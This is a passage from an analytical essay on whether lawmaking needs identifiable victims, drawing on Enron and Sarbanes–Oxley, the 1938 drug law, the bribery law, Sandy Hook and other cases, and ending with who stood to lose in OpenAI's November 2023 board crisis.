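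The freeze nevertheless got much of the attention, probably because it was the easiest part to resent. Executives had sold about $128 million of Enron stock that year, but workers who wanted to sell had been unable to. Some senators thought the focus on the freeze was a distraction. In *Retirement Insecurity*, his opening statement as chairman of the February hearing, Lieberman (2002) argued that the real problem was that workers had so much money in one company. He criticized President Bush's pension plan for concentrating on the freeze, "the straw that may have broken the camel's back", and doing little about that underlying problem.

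### A bill that stalled

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act came from the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which oversee the securities markets, not from the pension hearings. Anderson (2003), in *Enron*, a Congressional Research Service chronology, lists the witnesses at the two committees' Enron hearings. They included accountants, professors, investor groups and five former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but no rank-and-file Enron employee or retiree. The Senate committee's hearings focused on Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and on weak supervision of auditors generally, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

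The people who wrote the bill heard mostly about auditing, but this doesn't prove that the retirees were irrelevant to it. Anderson's list omits the June panel at the Judiciary Committee, and members of the two committees could have read about the retirees in newspapers. Damon Silvers, a lawyer for the AFL-CIO union federation who had testified at the same December hearing as Farmer and Prestwood, also appeared before both committees.

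The best account of what happened next is *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005), in which a law professor who disliked the result follows the legislation through both chambers. Republicans controlled the House, and Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, chaired its Financial Services Committee. His bill would have created a regulator for auditors but left its design to the SEC. It would also have banned auditors from selling two more consulting services to the companies they audited. It did not require executives to certify their companies' accounts, because the committee had rejected that idea by 30 votes to 29. On 24 April 2002, after one day of debate, the House passed the bill by 334 votes to 90. Democrats had first offered a stronger version and lost by 219 to 202. Most of them then voted for Oxley's bill because they did not want to explain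 to voters in November why they had opposed a law against corporate fraud.

In the Senate, Democrats had a majority of one. Paul Sarbanes, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee, wanted a tougher law than Oxley's, but he needed until the end of May to write one that all the committee's Democrats would accept. The leading Republican on the committee was Phil Gramm of Texas, whose wife sat on Enron's board. The committee's Republicans filed 123 amendments, 77 of them Gramm's. Sarbanes overcame this opposition by making a deal with Michael Enzi, the only certified public accountant in the Senate, who agreed to support the bill if accountants could hold up to two seats on the new regulator's board. On 18 June the committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 4, with six of its ten Republicans in favour.

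The delay continued after the committee vote. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, could at most try to schedule a full Senate vote for some time after the August recess, and opponents were already saying that Enron's moment had passed. Farmer and Prestwood appeared before the Judiciary Committee the next day, six months after their first testimony. The public had known about Enron's victims all that time, and the Senate still had no firm date for a vote.

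### WorldCom and the falling market

On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom disclosed accounting improprieties that had hidden $3.8 billion of expenses, a figure that later rose above $7 billion. Arthur Andersen had audited WorldCom as well as Enron. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, the largest such filing in American history at the time. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* puts the loss to its shareholders at more than $180 billion.

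Daschle now predicted 80 votes for the Sarbanes bill and moved it up to July. Gramm, who had thought the pressure was over, stopped trying to keep the bill off the floor. Oxley complained that "summary executions would get about 85 votes in the Senate right now." According to a legal newspaper that Romano quotes, the accountants' lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit".

Share prices were falling at the same time. On 23 July, two trading days after WorldCom's bankruptcy filing, the S&P 500 index of large American companies closed more than a third lower than a year earlier. Romano doubts that the bill's progress caused the fall, or that the bill stopped it. By October the index was back near its July low, and she thinks investors were mostly reacting to the economy. But with elections four months away, senators thought they had to respond. Harry Reid of Nevada told the Senate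 on 10 July that the market had dropped almost 300 points that day and that "we need to do something" to restore confidence.

The Senate passed its bill on 15 July by 97 votes to 0. House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a final text that kept most of that bill. On 25 July the House approved the final text by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. (The SEC Historical Society gives the same counts but with the dates of earlier votes.) Bush signed the Act on 30 July.

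WorldCom had concentrated victims too. Its employees lost over $1.1 billion in their 401(k) accounts because they had held the company's stock. But the *Washington Post* reported that total on 10 July, when the Senate was already debating the bill. Daschle had moved the vote as soon as the fraud became public, before anyone had added up the workers' losses. Senators who remembered Enron could guess that WorldCom's employees would suffer as well, but in the debate they talked about the market and investors' confidence. Investors' losses were real and visible, but they were spread across tens of millions of people.

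### What senators debated

Congress had ample information about Enron. Romano notes that ten committees held more than forty hearings on it between December 2001 and February 2003. She complains that very little of this work addressed the parts of the Act that changed how companies govern themselves. She examined four: independent audit committees, limits on the other services auditors may sell to their clients, the ban on company loans to executives, and the requirement that executives certify company accounts.

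She measured how much attention each issue got by counting the senators who mentioned it during the debate on 8–12 and 15 July. Fifty-three senators mentioned at least one.

| Issue | Senators who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Tougher criminal penalties | 23 |
| The new regulator for auditors | 21 |
| Limits on auditors' consulting work | 21 |
| Accounting for executives' stock options | 13 |
| Certification of accounts by executives | 9 |
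| Independent audit committees | 8 |
| Loans to executives | 6 |

Of the four governance rules, only the limits on consulting got a real debate. Senators mentioned the others almost only when listing what they liked about the bill. The loan ban was an especially late addition. Sarbanes's committee had decided only to make companies disclose such loans, because some witnesses saw good reasons for them. On 9 July Bush urged companies to stop making them. Three days later Charles Schumer of New York proposed a ban, and the Senate accepted it without discussion or a recorded vote.

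Some of the other ideas were much older. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, had tried to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to their clients. The accounting firms fought him, members of both parties in Congress took their side, and he had to settle for much less. In 2002 Levitt and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, advised the Democrats who were writing the new bills, and most of what he had wanted went into the Act. Levitt is a clear example of a policy entrepreneur. His proposal had changed little since 2000, but the accountants had lost their credibility and television news was covering corporate scandals far more. Between January and July 2002, 471 of the 613 business stories on the main networks' evening programmes were about corporate scandals, compared with 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001.

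Romano thinks this is a bad way to make law. She reads the research as showing that the four rules were unlikely to help investors much. Some of that research existed in 2002, but Congress ignored it. She attributes this to the crisis, which left little time for debate and silenced the business groups that would have objected. She argues that Congress should build safeguards into laws it passes in emergencies.

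Coffee answered such critics with his theory that investors are a latent group, which the financial industry defeats except after a crash. If he is right, comparing the Act with a better law that Congress might have written calmly makes no sense, because in calm times Congress would have passed no law. Levitt's defeat in 2000 is good evidence for this. On his view, safeguards such as an expiry date would also have a drawback, since they would reopen the question after the public had stopped paying attention.

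Romano and Coffee disagree less than it seems, because Romano mainly asks whether the rules were any good, while Coffee asks how any rules could have passed. Her count is strong evidence that senators paid little attention to the audit committee rule and the loan ban. It is weaker evidence against the consulting limits, because regulators and accountants had argued about those for years before the Senate's week of debate. Both accounts explain the Act by a market crisis, a discredited industry and people with proposals ready, and neither explanation depends on the ruined employees having been more than part of the scandal.

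### What the retirees got

Workers and retirees had made several specific requests. The table compares them with what Congress did.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a trading freeze | Miller | 30 days' notice, in the 2002 Act |
| A limit on how long a freeze can last | Miller | None |
| Changes to compulsory matches in company stock | Miller | A right to sell the stock after three years' service, in August 2006 |
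| A limit on the share of an account in company stock | Miller | None |
| Severe and swift punishment | Farmer | Longer maximum prison sentences and new crimes, in the 2002 Act |
| Their savings back | Farmer, Prestwood | Nothing from the Act; hundreds of employees joined a lawsuit |

The victims' greatest success was on punishment. The Judiciary Committee, which had heard Farmer and Prestwood in June, supplied the criminal provisions that the Senate added in July, including the one that makes it a crime for executives to certify false accounts. More senators talked about penalties than about any other topic Romano counted. But Bush was also calling for harsher sentences, and the House rushed through its own criminal bill. Longer sentences for fraud were easy to vote for because no organised group wanted to defend fraud. So the retirees may have helped, but how much is unclear.

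Section 306 of the Act usually requires retirement plan administrators to give participants 30 days' notice of a trading freeze. During the freeze, directors and senior executives may not trade company stock that they received through their jobs. Executives selling while their employees were locked in was the part of the Enron story that had made people angriest.

A notice 30 days before 26 October would have been due on 26 September, the day Lay called the shares a bargain at $27. Enron did warn its Portland staff by email on 28 September, but according to Miller the email did not reach retirees or workers without a computer. A retiree who had received a notice and sold everything that week would have kept about a third of what the shares had been worth in January, a lot more than Farmer kept. But few people would have sold, because Enron's chief executive was recommending the stock and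 the company had not yet admitted that its accounts were wrong.

Employees waited four more years for the right to sell stock that their employer had contributed. Walker told senators that most members of a Labor Department working group had recommended something like it in 1997, and Bush's plan of early 2002 included it. In March 2003 a House committee approved a bill with this right by 29 votes to 19, but the bill did not become law. Congress granted the right in the Pension Protection Act, which passed the House by 279 to 131 and the Senate by 93 to 5, and Bush signed it on 17 August 2006.

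Enron was not the main reason for that law either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of the Pension Protection Act of 2006* (2007), Congress acted because several large companies, including United Airlines and Bethlehem Steel, had defaulted on their traditional pensions. The federal pension insurer had to take over those plans, and by 2005 its liabilities exceeded its assets by $22.7 billion. If it had run out of money, Congress would probably have had to rescue it, because 44 million Americans had earned benefits in the pensions it insured. The rule on company stock was a small part of the law. It let employees sell stock they had bought with their own contributions, and those with three years' service could also sell stock their employer had contributed. Employers could phase in this second right over three years for stock they had contributed before 2007.

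Engelhardt (2011), in *The Pension Protection Act of 2006 and Diversification of Employer Stock*, measured the new rule's effect by comparing plans that had to follow it with similar exempt plans, before and after it took effect. Company stock had averaged 37% of assets in the covered plans, and the rule reduced that share by about 7 percentage points. In 2009 two-thirds of the covered plans still had more than 10% of their assets in company stock, the legal maximum for a traditional pension. The rule would have done little at Enron, because employees could already sell the stock they had chosen to buy, and only 11% of their Enron stock came from the company match. A limit on company stock would have protected them much better, but Congress has never passed one for 401(k) accounts.

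### Why the most concentrated victims waited longest

The people with the largest individual losses got some help with trading freezes in 2002 and waited until 2006 for the rest. Shareholders, whose losses were far more spread out, got a major law within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy. One would expect the reverse if Congress simply responded to whoever had lost the most.

One reason is that the two reforms had different opponents. Accountants had been the main opponents of audit reform, and they could hardly keep resisting after Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of both Enron and WorldCom. Employers in general opposed pension reform, and most of them had done nothing wrong. Walker listed their reasons for liking matches in company stock. Issuing stock has little immediate effect on a company's reported profits, the company can deduct the stock's value for tax purposes, and employees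 are less likely than outside investors to sell to a hostile bidder. Employers could also make a credible threat, because no law requires them to offer a 401(k) or a match, and some might stop matching if Congress made it less attractive. Members of Congress who wanted to help workers had to take that risk seriously.

Business was also divided over the Sarbanes bill. The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported it, while the Chamber of Commerce, which has many small firms as members, did not. Large corporations lost little from stricter rules for auditors if those rules brought investors back. They were also the companies most likely to match employees' retirement contributions with company stock, so they had more to lose from a pension bill.

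Different committees also handled the two problems, so the pension proposals did not move when the accounting bill did. After WorldCom, senators wanted to reassure investors that they could trust company accounts again, and a rule about what employees could do with matched stock would not have done that. The accounting bill did include Section 306, but that section was short, cost employers almost nothing and was hard to oppose in public.

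Finally, a group can be very good at showing that something terrible has happened and still have no simple bill to ask for. It was not obvious what the law should do for people in Farmer's position. Lieberman wanted to deal with over-concentration, which could mean limiting how much of their employer's stock workers could buy. Many workers had freely chosen to buy that stock and had done well from it for years. The victims' clearest demand was for their money, and Congress left that to the courts.

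### Would Enron alone have been enough?

The SEC Historical Society argues that Enron by itself would have produced only a modest law, probably based on the Oxley bill. Good evidence supports this. By early June the Sarbanes bill was stuck, its opponents thought they had won, and Daschle had no prospect of a vote before autumn. Jon Corzine, a Democrat on the Banking Committee, said the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals.

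The argument is a little overstated, though. Sarbanes had won over six of the ten Republicans on his committee a week before WorldCom's announcement. An election was coming, and the rule on certifying accounts had failed in the House committee by only one vote. If the Senate had passed the bill in September, negotiators might have agreed on a compromise between the House and Senate versions. Fraud and self-dealing also came to light at Adelphia, Global Crossing and Tyco in the months before WorldCom, so "Enron alone" doesn't quite describe that period. Without WorldCom, the most likely result would still have been a weaker law, or the same debate continuing into 2003.

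The House vote in April is the best evidence for claim A, that the Act needed identifiable losers. Nearly four-fifths of the members who voted supported a bill to regulate auditors. By then the country had seen Farmer, Prestwood and many other victims, while WorldCom's fraud was still secret and the market had only begun to fall steeply. However, members had also seen a company worth tens of billions of dollars collapse because its accounts were false, and they would have wanted to respond to that even if every employee had sold their shares in time.

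Claim A is hard to defend for the much stronger law that Congress passed. The retirees were as visible in May as in July, so their testimony doesn't explain the timing. Congress acted when it did because, between those months, the country learned of a larger fraud, shareholders lost much more money, and the election got closer. The Act's content also counts against claim A, since most of it protected investors and followed proposals that Levitt and others had made before Enron failed.

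A weaker version of the claim still holds. Congress did not act until after the losses had happened. Levitt had warned about auditors' conflicts of interest in 2000, when few voters could see any harm from them, and Congress sided with the auditors. The retirees may also have made the scandal easier to understand and harder for senators to ignore, which would have helped the bill even if they did not determine when it passed. We can't test that, but Congress seems to have needed a large, visible loss and an industry that could no longer defend itself. Most of that loss fell on people who each lost a modest part of their savings.

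## Past reforms with and without identifiable victims

People who think lawmakers wait for victims usually have cases other than Enron in mind, such as a poisonous medicine that led to a drug law. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Their examples include the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the sedative thalidomide, which caused birth defects, each of which had thousands of victims. They also include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the meatpacking industry, and Ralph Nader's research on car safety, which exposed dangers but were not disasters themselves.

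### Why a list of laws proves little

A list of laws that followed tragedies leaves out the tragedies after which legislators did nothing and the laws they passed without a tragedy. Finding out whether victims make reform more likely requires comparing how often laws follow events with victims and events without them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 tragedies with identifiable victims and 5,000 warnings without any, and that its legislature passes 20 laws after each kind of event. Victims aren't necessary for a law, since half the laws followed warnings without them, but someone who studied only the tragedies that led to laws could miss this. Victims aren't sufficient either, since 180 tragedies led to no law. Yet a law is 25 times as likely after a tragedy (10%) as after a warning without victims (0.4%). The victims might not be the cause of that difference, because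 events that kill people also tend to be larger and to get more news coverage.

Nobody has the real numbers. What history offers is cases, and the table has one for each combination.

| | Federal law | No federal law |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifiable victims** | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937: a drug safety law in 1938 | Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012: no major gun law until 2022 |
| **No identifiable victims** | Disclosures of foreign bribery, 1973–77: the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 | Warning about financial derivatives, 1998: Congress blocked new rules |

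### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs that could cure streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. The company did no safety tests, and the law did not require any. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) put the number of deaths at 105, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 34 of the dead were children.

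The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the bottles, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It seized the medicine on a labeling technicality. The word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

By then, a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had been before Congress for more than four years. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, a law professor who had helped write the first version of the bill, is the fullest account of its progress. Medicine makers wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising, and apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. Consumers were hard to organise,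 though national women's organisations lobbied persistently for the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. In June 1936 both chambers passed versions of the bill, but it died when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police advertising that affected health.

After the deaths, the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture, which then included the FDA, for a full report. A mother had written to President Roosevelt about her daughter Joan, begging him to stop "such sales of drugs that will take little lives". *Drugs that will take little lives*, from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, says the department's report included a victim's photograph and a letter. Royal Copeland, the New York senator and doctor who had sponsored the main bill from the start, then introduced a short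 separate one. It barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines unless the Secretary of Agriculture had found it was not unsafe. The Senate passed this bill without debate on 5 May 1938. A House committee added a fuller version by Virgil Chapman, a Kentucky congressman, to the main bill, and the two became law together.

This was a large change because the people who drafted the 1933 bill had worked within the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after a product was on sale. Cavers thought that a broad licensing system would have had no chance in Congress. He also thought the poisoning might well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. The deaths therefore sped up the existing proposal and also prompted a new one that dealt directly with what had killed the victims.

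The deaths did much less for the rest of the bill. In March 1938, five months after them, Congress left food and drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, as the medicine makers wanted. On 1 June the House passed the main bill with a section that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts suspend an FDA regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture had said that keeping the old law would be better than accepting this. The dispute, which had started with apples, could still have defeated the bill that month, but House and Senate negotiators softened the section, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

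Writers disagree about how much the deaths contributed to the Act. The FDA credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and moving the bill through Congress. Wax told The Scientist that "it took a disaster like this to get the senators to vote". Cavers, who was closer to the events, wrote that the passage of some new law was seldom in doubt and that the fight was over how strong it would be. He attributed only the section on new drugs to the deaths. His account fits the votes better, but he had helped write the bill and was hardly neutral about it. The deaths may also have made opponents more willing to compromise in ways that left no record.

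Other drugs had also killed people before the elixir did. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained at the time that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for years, and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. The same bill was already before Congress, but those deaths and injuries had produced no comparable change. The elixir differed in that its victims died within about two months, from one product made by one company, while inspectors searched for the remaining bottles and newspapers printed warnings. The contrast with dinitrophenol is evidence that victims matter most to reform when their deaths come close together and have an obvious cause.

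Twenty-four years later, Congress strengthened the law after thalidomide. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), most of the harm was abroad, and the drug caused only 17 abnormal births in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it. The 1962 amendments gave the agency more time to reject a drug and required evidence that drugs were effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement was in a bill already pending, and the complaints about thalidomide concerned its safety, which suggests that victims may help to pass provisions that have little to do with their injuries.

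*Certified Safe* uses this history to argue that frontier AI developers should need a regulator's approval before training and releasing their most capable models. It compares the present to the quiet period before the elixir. The comparison is a fair warning about what can happen when companies choose their own tests, but it is weaker evidence about how laws come about, since the example was chosen because a law followed.

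### The bribery law of 1977

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. It also requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls, which makes it a forerunner of section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

The law grew out of the Watergate scandal. In 1973 investigators discovered that large companies had made illegal donations to President Nixon's re-election campaign. Stanley Sporkin, an enforcement lawyer at the SEC, wondered how the companies had recorded these payments in accounts that shareholders relied on. His staff found secret funds, which some companies had also used to bribe foreign officials. The SEC could not investigate every large company, so it offered them a better chance of avoiding enforcement if they investigated themselves and disclosed the results.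 By 1977, according to the House committee that handled the bill, more than 400 companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments totaling well over $300 million. More than 100 of them were among the country's 500 largest industrial companies.

Some of the disclosures caused trouble abroad. Japanese prosecutors arrested a former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, over money from the aircraft maker Lockheed. United Brands, a banana company, had paid $1.25 million for a lower export tax in Honduras. Senator Frank Church questioned executives at public hearings, and William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, took up the legislation. The Senate passed an early version by 86 votes to 0 in September 1976, but the House did not act before the session ended. President Ford had wanted only to make companies disclose such payments, but Jimmy Carter supported a ban and signed it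 into law in December 1977.

Hondurans lost tax revenue because of the bribes, and rival companies lost contracts, often without knowing why. But these losses were spread out or hidden, and most of the losers could not vote in American elections. Shareholders may even have gained from the extra business. The bill's supporters didn't need a witness like Janice Farmer, the Enron retiree, to prove that something had gone wrong, because hundreds of companies had already confessed. The confessions also made it hard to oppose the bill. Some companies argued that their foreign competitors would go on paying bribes, but few executives wanted to defend bribery at a televised hearing.

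Sporkin and Proxmire were policy entrepreneurs of the kind James Q. Wilson described, working for a cause that had no organised constituency. The case is unusual, though, because Watergate had made the public and Congress exceptionally suspicious of secret money. Although the bribery had no identifiable victims, companies had already paid the bribes, and investigators could name the recipients.

A law passed without identifiable victims may be easier to weaken later, because no one will testify about the harm it would have spared them. Congress narrowed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1988, and President Trump paused its enforcement for several months in 2025. But John Coffee found that financial laws passed after crashes were weakened too, even though many people had lost money, so the lack of victims may not be the reason.

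### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, mechanical faults and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation, and nobody died at the time. But officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger, and about 140,000 people temporarily left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier.

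President Carter appointed a commission, and its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to tighten its requirements for operator training, emergency planning and control room design. In June 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and told the regulator to require emergency plans. The electricity companies had already founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to set standards and inspect their plants.

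So a near miss can change how an industry operates within about a year. But most of the change didn't require a new law, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every commercial reactor in the country and could impose stricter conditions itself. Congress has created no such regulator for frontier AI developers, so it would have to pass a bill before a similar scare could have the same effect.

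Although the accident was a near miss for the public, it ruined a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion. Other electricity companies could see that an accident at any plant might turn the country against all of them. They were a small group with a great deal at stake, which by Mancur Olson's reasoning made it fairly easy for them to organise. The families who evacuated were also frightened for themselves, though they turned out not to be casualties.

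### Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children aged six and seven and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. It's hard to think of victims who would move the public more, and many of their families campaigned for stricter gun laws. Several parents lobbied senators in person, and one mother, Francine Wheeler, gave President Barack Obama's weekly address in his place.

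The main proposal, from Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, was a modest one to extend background checks on buyers to sales at gun shows and on the internet. In polls, about nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers. On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor of the proposal, which failed because it needed 60 votes. A proposed ban on assault weapons got 40 votes.

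Victims were not enough to get any of these proposals passed. No one defended Massengill by arguing that antifreeze belonged in medicine, but millions of Americans believed that gun control was wrong, and the National Rifle Association could tell senators that its members would vote on that issue alone. Far more people supported background checks, but for most of them guns were one concern among many.

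People also disagreed about what had caused the deaths. The association blamed a lack of security and proposed armed guards in every school. This is typical, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). School shootings get a lot of attention but don't often change policy, because each side of a bitter dispute floods the debate with its own version of the problem and its own solution, partly to leave less room for the other's.

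Although there was no federal law, New York and Connecticut both tightened their gun laws within four months. But victims don't determine whether new laws tighten or loosen restrictions. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared American states after mass shootings and at other times. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by about 15%. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 75%. In states with Democratic legislatures, the study found no significant effect on new laws. This study is much better evidence than a list of famous laws, because it includes shootings that no new law followed.

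Congress did pass a small law in 2018 that pushed agencies to send missing records to the background-check system. It passed a more substantial one in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. That law added checks on buyers under 21 and funded state programmes, including those that take guns from people a court considers dangerous. It didn't include the broader checks that had failed in 2013. The victims in Uvalde were very like those at Sandy Hook, so something else must explain why Congress acted after one shooting and not the other. Lawsuits and financial trouble had weakened the National Rifle Association, and the sponsors asked for less than in 2013, but two events are too few to show how much either mattered.

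### Warnings that came to nothing

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether the government should regulate the large market in derivatives that firms traded privately with each other. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly objected. That September, Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and 14 financial firms put in about $3.6 billion to save it. The losers were mostly rich investors and the fund's own partners. Congress responded by temporarily barring Born's agency from making new rules, and in 2000 it passed a law that exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

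Histories include this case because private derivatives made the 2008 financial crisis worse, and Congress then regulated them. Without the crisis, few people would remember Born's question. Most unheeded warnings are not followed by such a crisis and leave little behind except a report or a failed bill. Members of a typical recent Congress introduce well over 10,000 bills in two years and pass a few hundred, and most of the failed bills involve no identifiable disaster.

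That makes this almost certainly the largest group of cases, and it's also the hardest to study. A researcher can list deadly accidents from official records, but has no obvious way to list the warnings that legislators ignored. Many of those warnings were also mistaken, and Congress was right to do nothing. Counting only the ones that came true would make legislators look more negligent than they were. But a researcher who leaves out the whole group can't tell how much victims raise the chance of a law, because that requires knowing how often laws pass without them.

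### Focusing events and organised groups

The political scientist Thomas Birkland tried to replace stories about individual disasters with something researchers could measure. Under his 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at the same time. It either causes harm or reveals "the possibility of future harms", and that harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community.

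An event can count as a focusing event without injuring anyone. Three Mile Island qualifies because it showed what a reactor could do to the people around it. The harm must be at least potentially concentrated, so a danger to everyone equally would fit the definition less well. The bribery disclosures also fit poorly, because companies made them over several years, but they still led to a law. Focusing events are evidently not the only way to get Congress's attention.

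Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand which of them will matter. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that much depended on who was organised to use them. Earthquake scientists and engineers were ready to press for policy changes after each quake. Hurricanes did great damage, but no comparable group was organised around them, so the discussion that followed was less about preventing the next disaster and more about relief. Environmental groups and industry fought over what each oil spill or nuclear accident meant.

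His finding helps explain the cases in the table. Copeland, the FDA and the women's organisations backed the drug bill, and the SEC backed the bribery bill. After Sandy Hook, there was an organised group on each side. But organisation explains less about why one side wins, since the drug industry was also organised in 1938 and the bill still passed.

Repeated events may also matter more than a single one. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that a single flood tended not to open the way for new policy, while accumulated experience of floods did. The Sarbanes bill fits this pattern, since it stalled after Enron and passed after WorldCom. DeLeo and colleagues studied COVID-19, which had killed more than two million people by early 2021. They concluded that it dominated the news and Congress's attention but was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was neither sudden nor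 confined to one place, and experts had expected a pandemic. They also found that it had not yet led to much learning about how to handle similar dangers, so even an enormous number of victims did not guarantee reforms that would protect future ones.

### Crashes and financial laws

Finance offers a longer series of cases. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), the legal historian Stuart Banner found that most major new rules on trading securities in 300 years of English and American history came soon after a crash. Roberta Romano later made the stronger claim that financial legislation in general is invariably driven by crises.

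Her claim is too strong. Seven major American financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, had quite different origins. A pandemic led to the CARES Act, which sent emergency money to households and businesses. Other laws owed more to a close election or a merger between large financial companies. In each case, an unexpected event unsettled existing arrangements, someone had an idea to promote, and a temporary coalition formed around that idea, usually after it had changed considerably.

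The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was created in response to a crisis, but an election shaped much of its design. A banking panic in 1907 led Congress to set up a commission, which produced more than 30 volumes of research. Its chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich, proposed a system that bankers would control. The Democrats opposed his plan in the 1912 election and won. President Woodrow Wilson then used much of the technical work but put a government board in charge, and Congress created the central bank in 1913. A different election result would probably have produced a different central bank.

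Banner's finding could still be correct, because he studied securities rules, while the seven laws include some that deregulated finance and one that mainly authorized spending. Crashes could be the usual cause of stricter investor protection rules even if they are not the usual cause of financial laws in general. Seven laws are also too few to establish how often crises matter, and a sample of laws again leaves out crises that produced none.

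Neither side of this argument is really about concentrated victims, though. If crashes do lead to securities laws, that supports the idea that legislators respond to past losses, but most of those losses may be widely spread, as with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The bribery law shows that identifiable victims are not necessary for a federal law on corporate conduct, and Sandy Hook shows that they are not sufficient. Whether victims speed up reform is harder to determine, because the answer depends on when one starts counting. Congress passed the drug law within nine months of the elixir deaths, but took more than four years after the first Watergate disclosures to pass the bribery law. Measured by time in Congress, however, the bribery law was faster. It passed less than two years after the first Senate vote, while the drug bill had spent five years in Congress.

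The best evidence that victims help reforms pass is the new-drug section of the 1938 Act. It went from politically unrealistic to uncontroversial in a few months, which is hard to explain without the deaths. This suggests that victims have the most influence over a narrow provision that would plainly have saved them, when the cause is clear and nobody respectable wants to defend it. For AI companies, victims would then do more to help pass a rule against one specific dangerous practice than a general law about how boards must oversee their chief executives.

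This evidence does not support a firm rule that lawmakers won't act before a material disaster. But the two successful reforms without victims followed actual events, bribes that companies had paid in one case and a reactor meltdown in the other. Passing a law against a danger that has not yet produced even a confession or an accident would be harder, and neither case shows whether lawmakers would do it.

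## Who loses when an AI company's governance fails

Claim B is that crises at AI companies have no identifiable losers, because the harms are speculative or diffuse. Most of the well-known crises have been at OpenAI, and in each of them employees, investors or one very rich donor stood to lose something specific. The employees and investors kept their money without needing a new law. The public, which OpenAI's charity exists to benefit, may have lost more than any of them, but it's hard to say how much or who could complain on its behalf.

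### Five days in November 2023

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so employees could turn shares into cash only when the company arranged a sale like this.

Each employee faced a large loss and knew who would be to blame, but the loss had not happened yet. Employees could also threaten to leave for Microsoft, which was much more effective than testifying to a committee because their departure would have left the board in charge of an almost empty company. Altman came back, and the share sale went ahead early in 2024.

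Investors came out well too. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Its shares fell by less than 2% that Friday and closed at a record high on Monday. Reuters reported that some of OpenAI's other investors were looking into suing the board. They would have had a weak case, because OpenAI had told investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the directors owed their duty to the mission. In October 2024 new investors valued the company at $157 billion, so those who had kept their stakes made a large profit.

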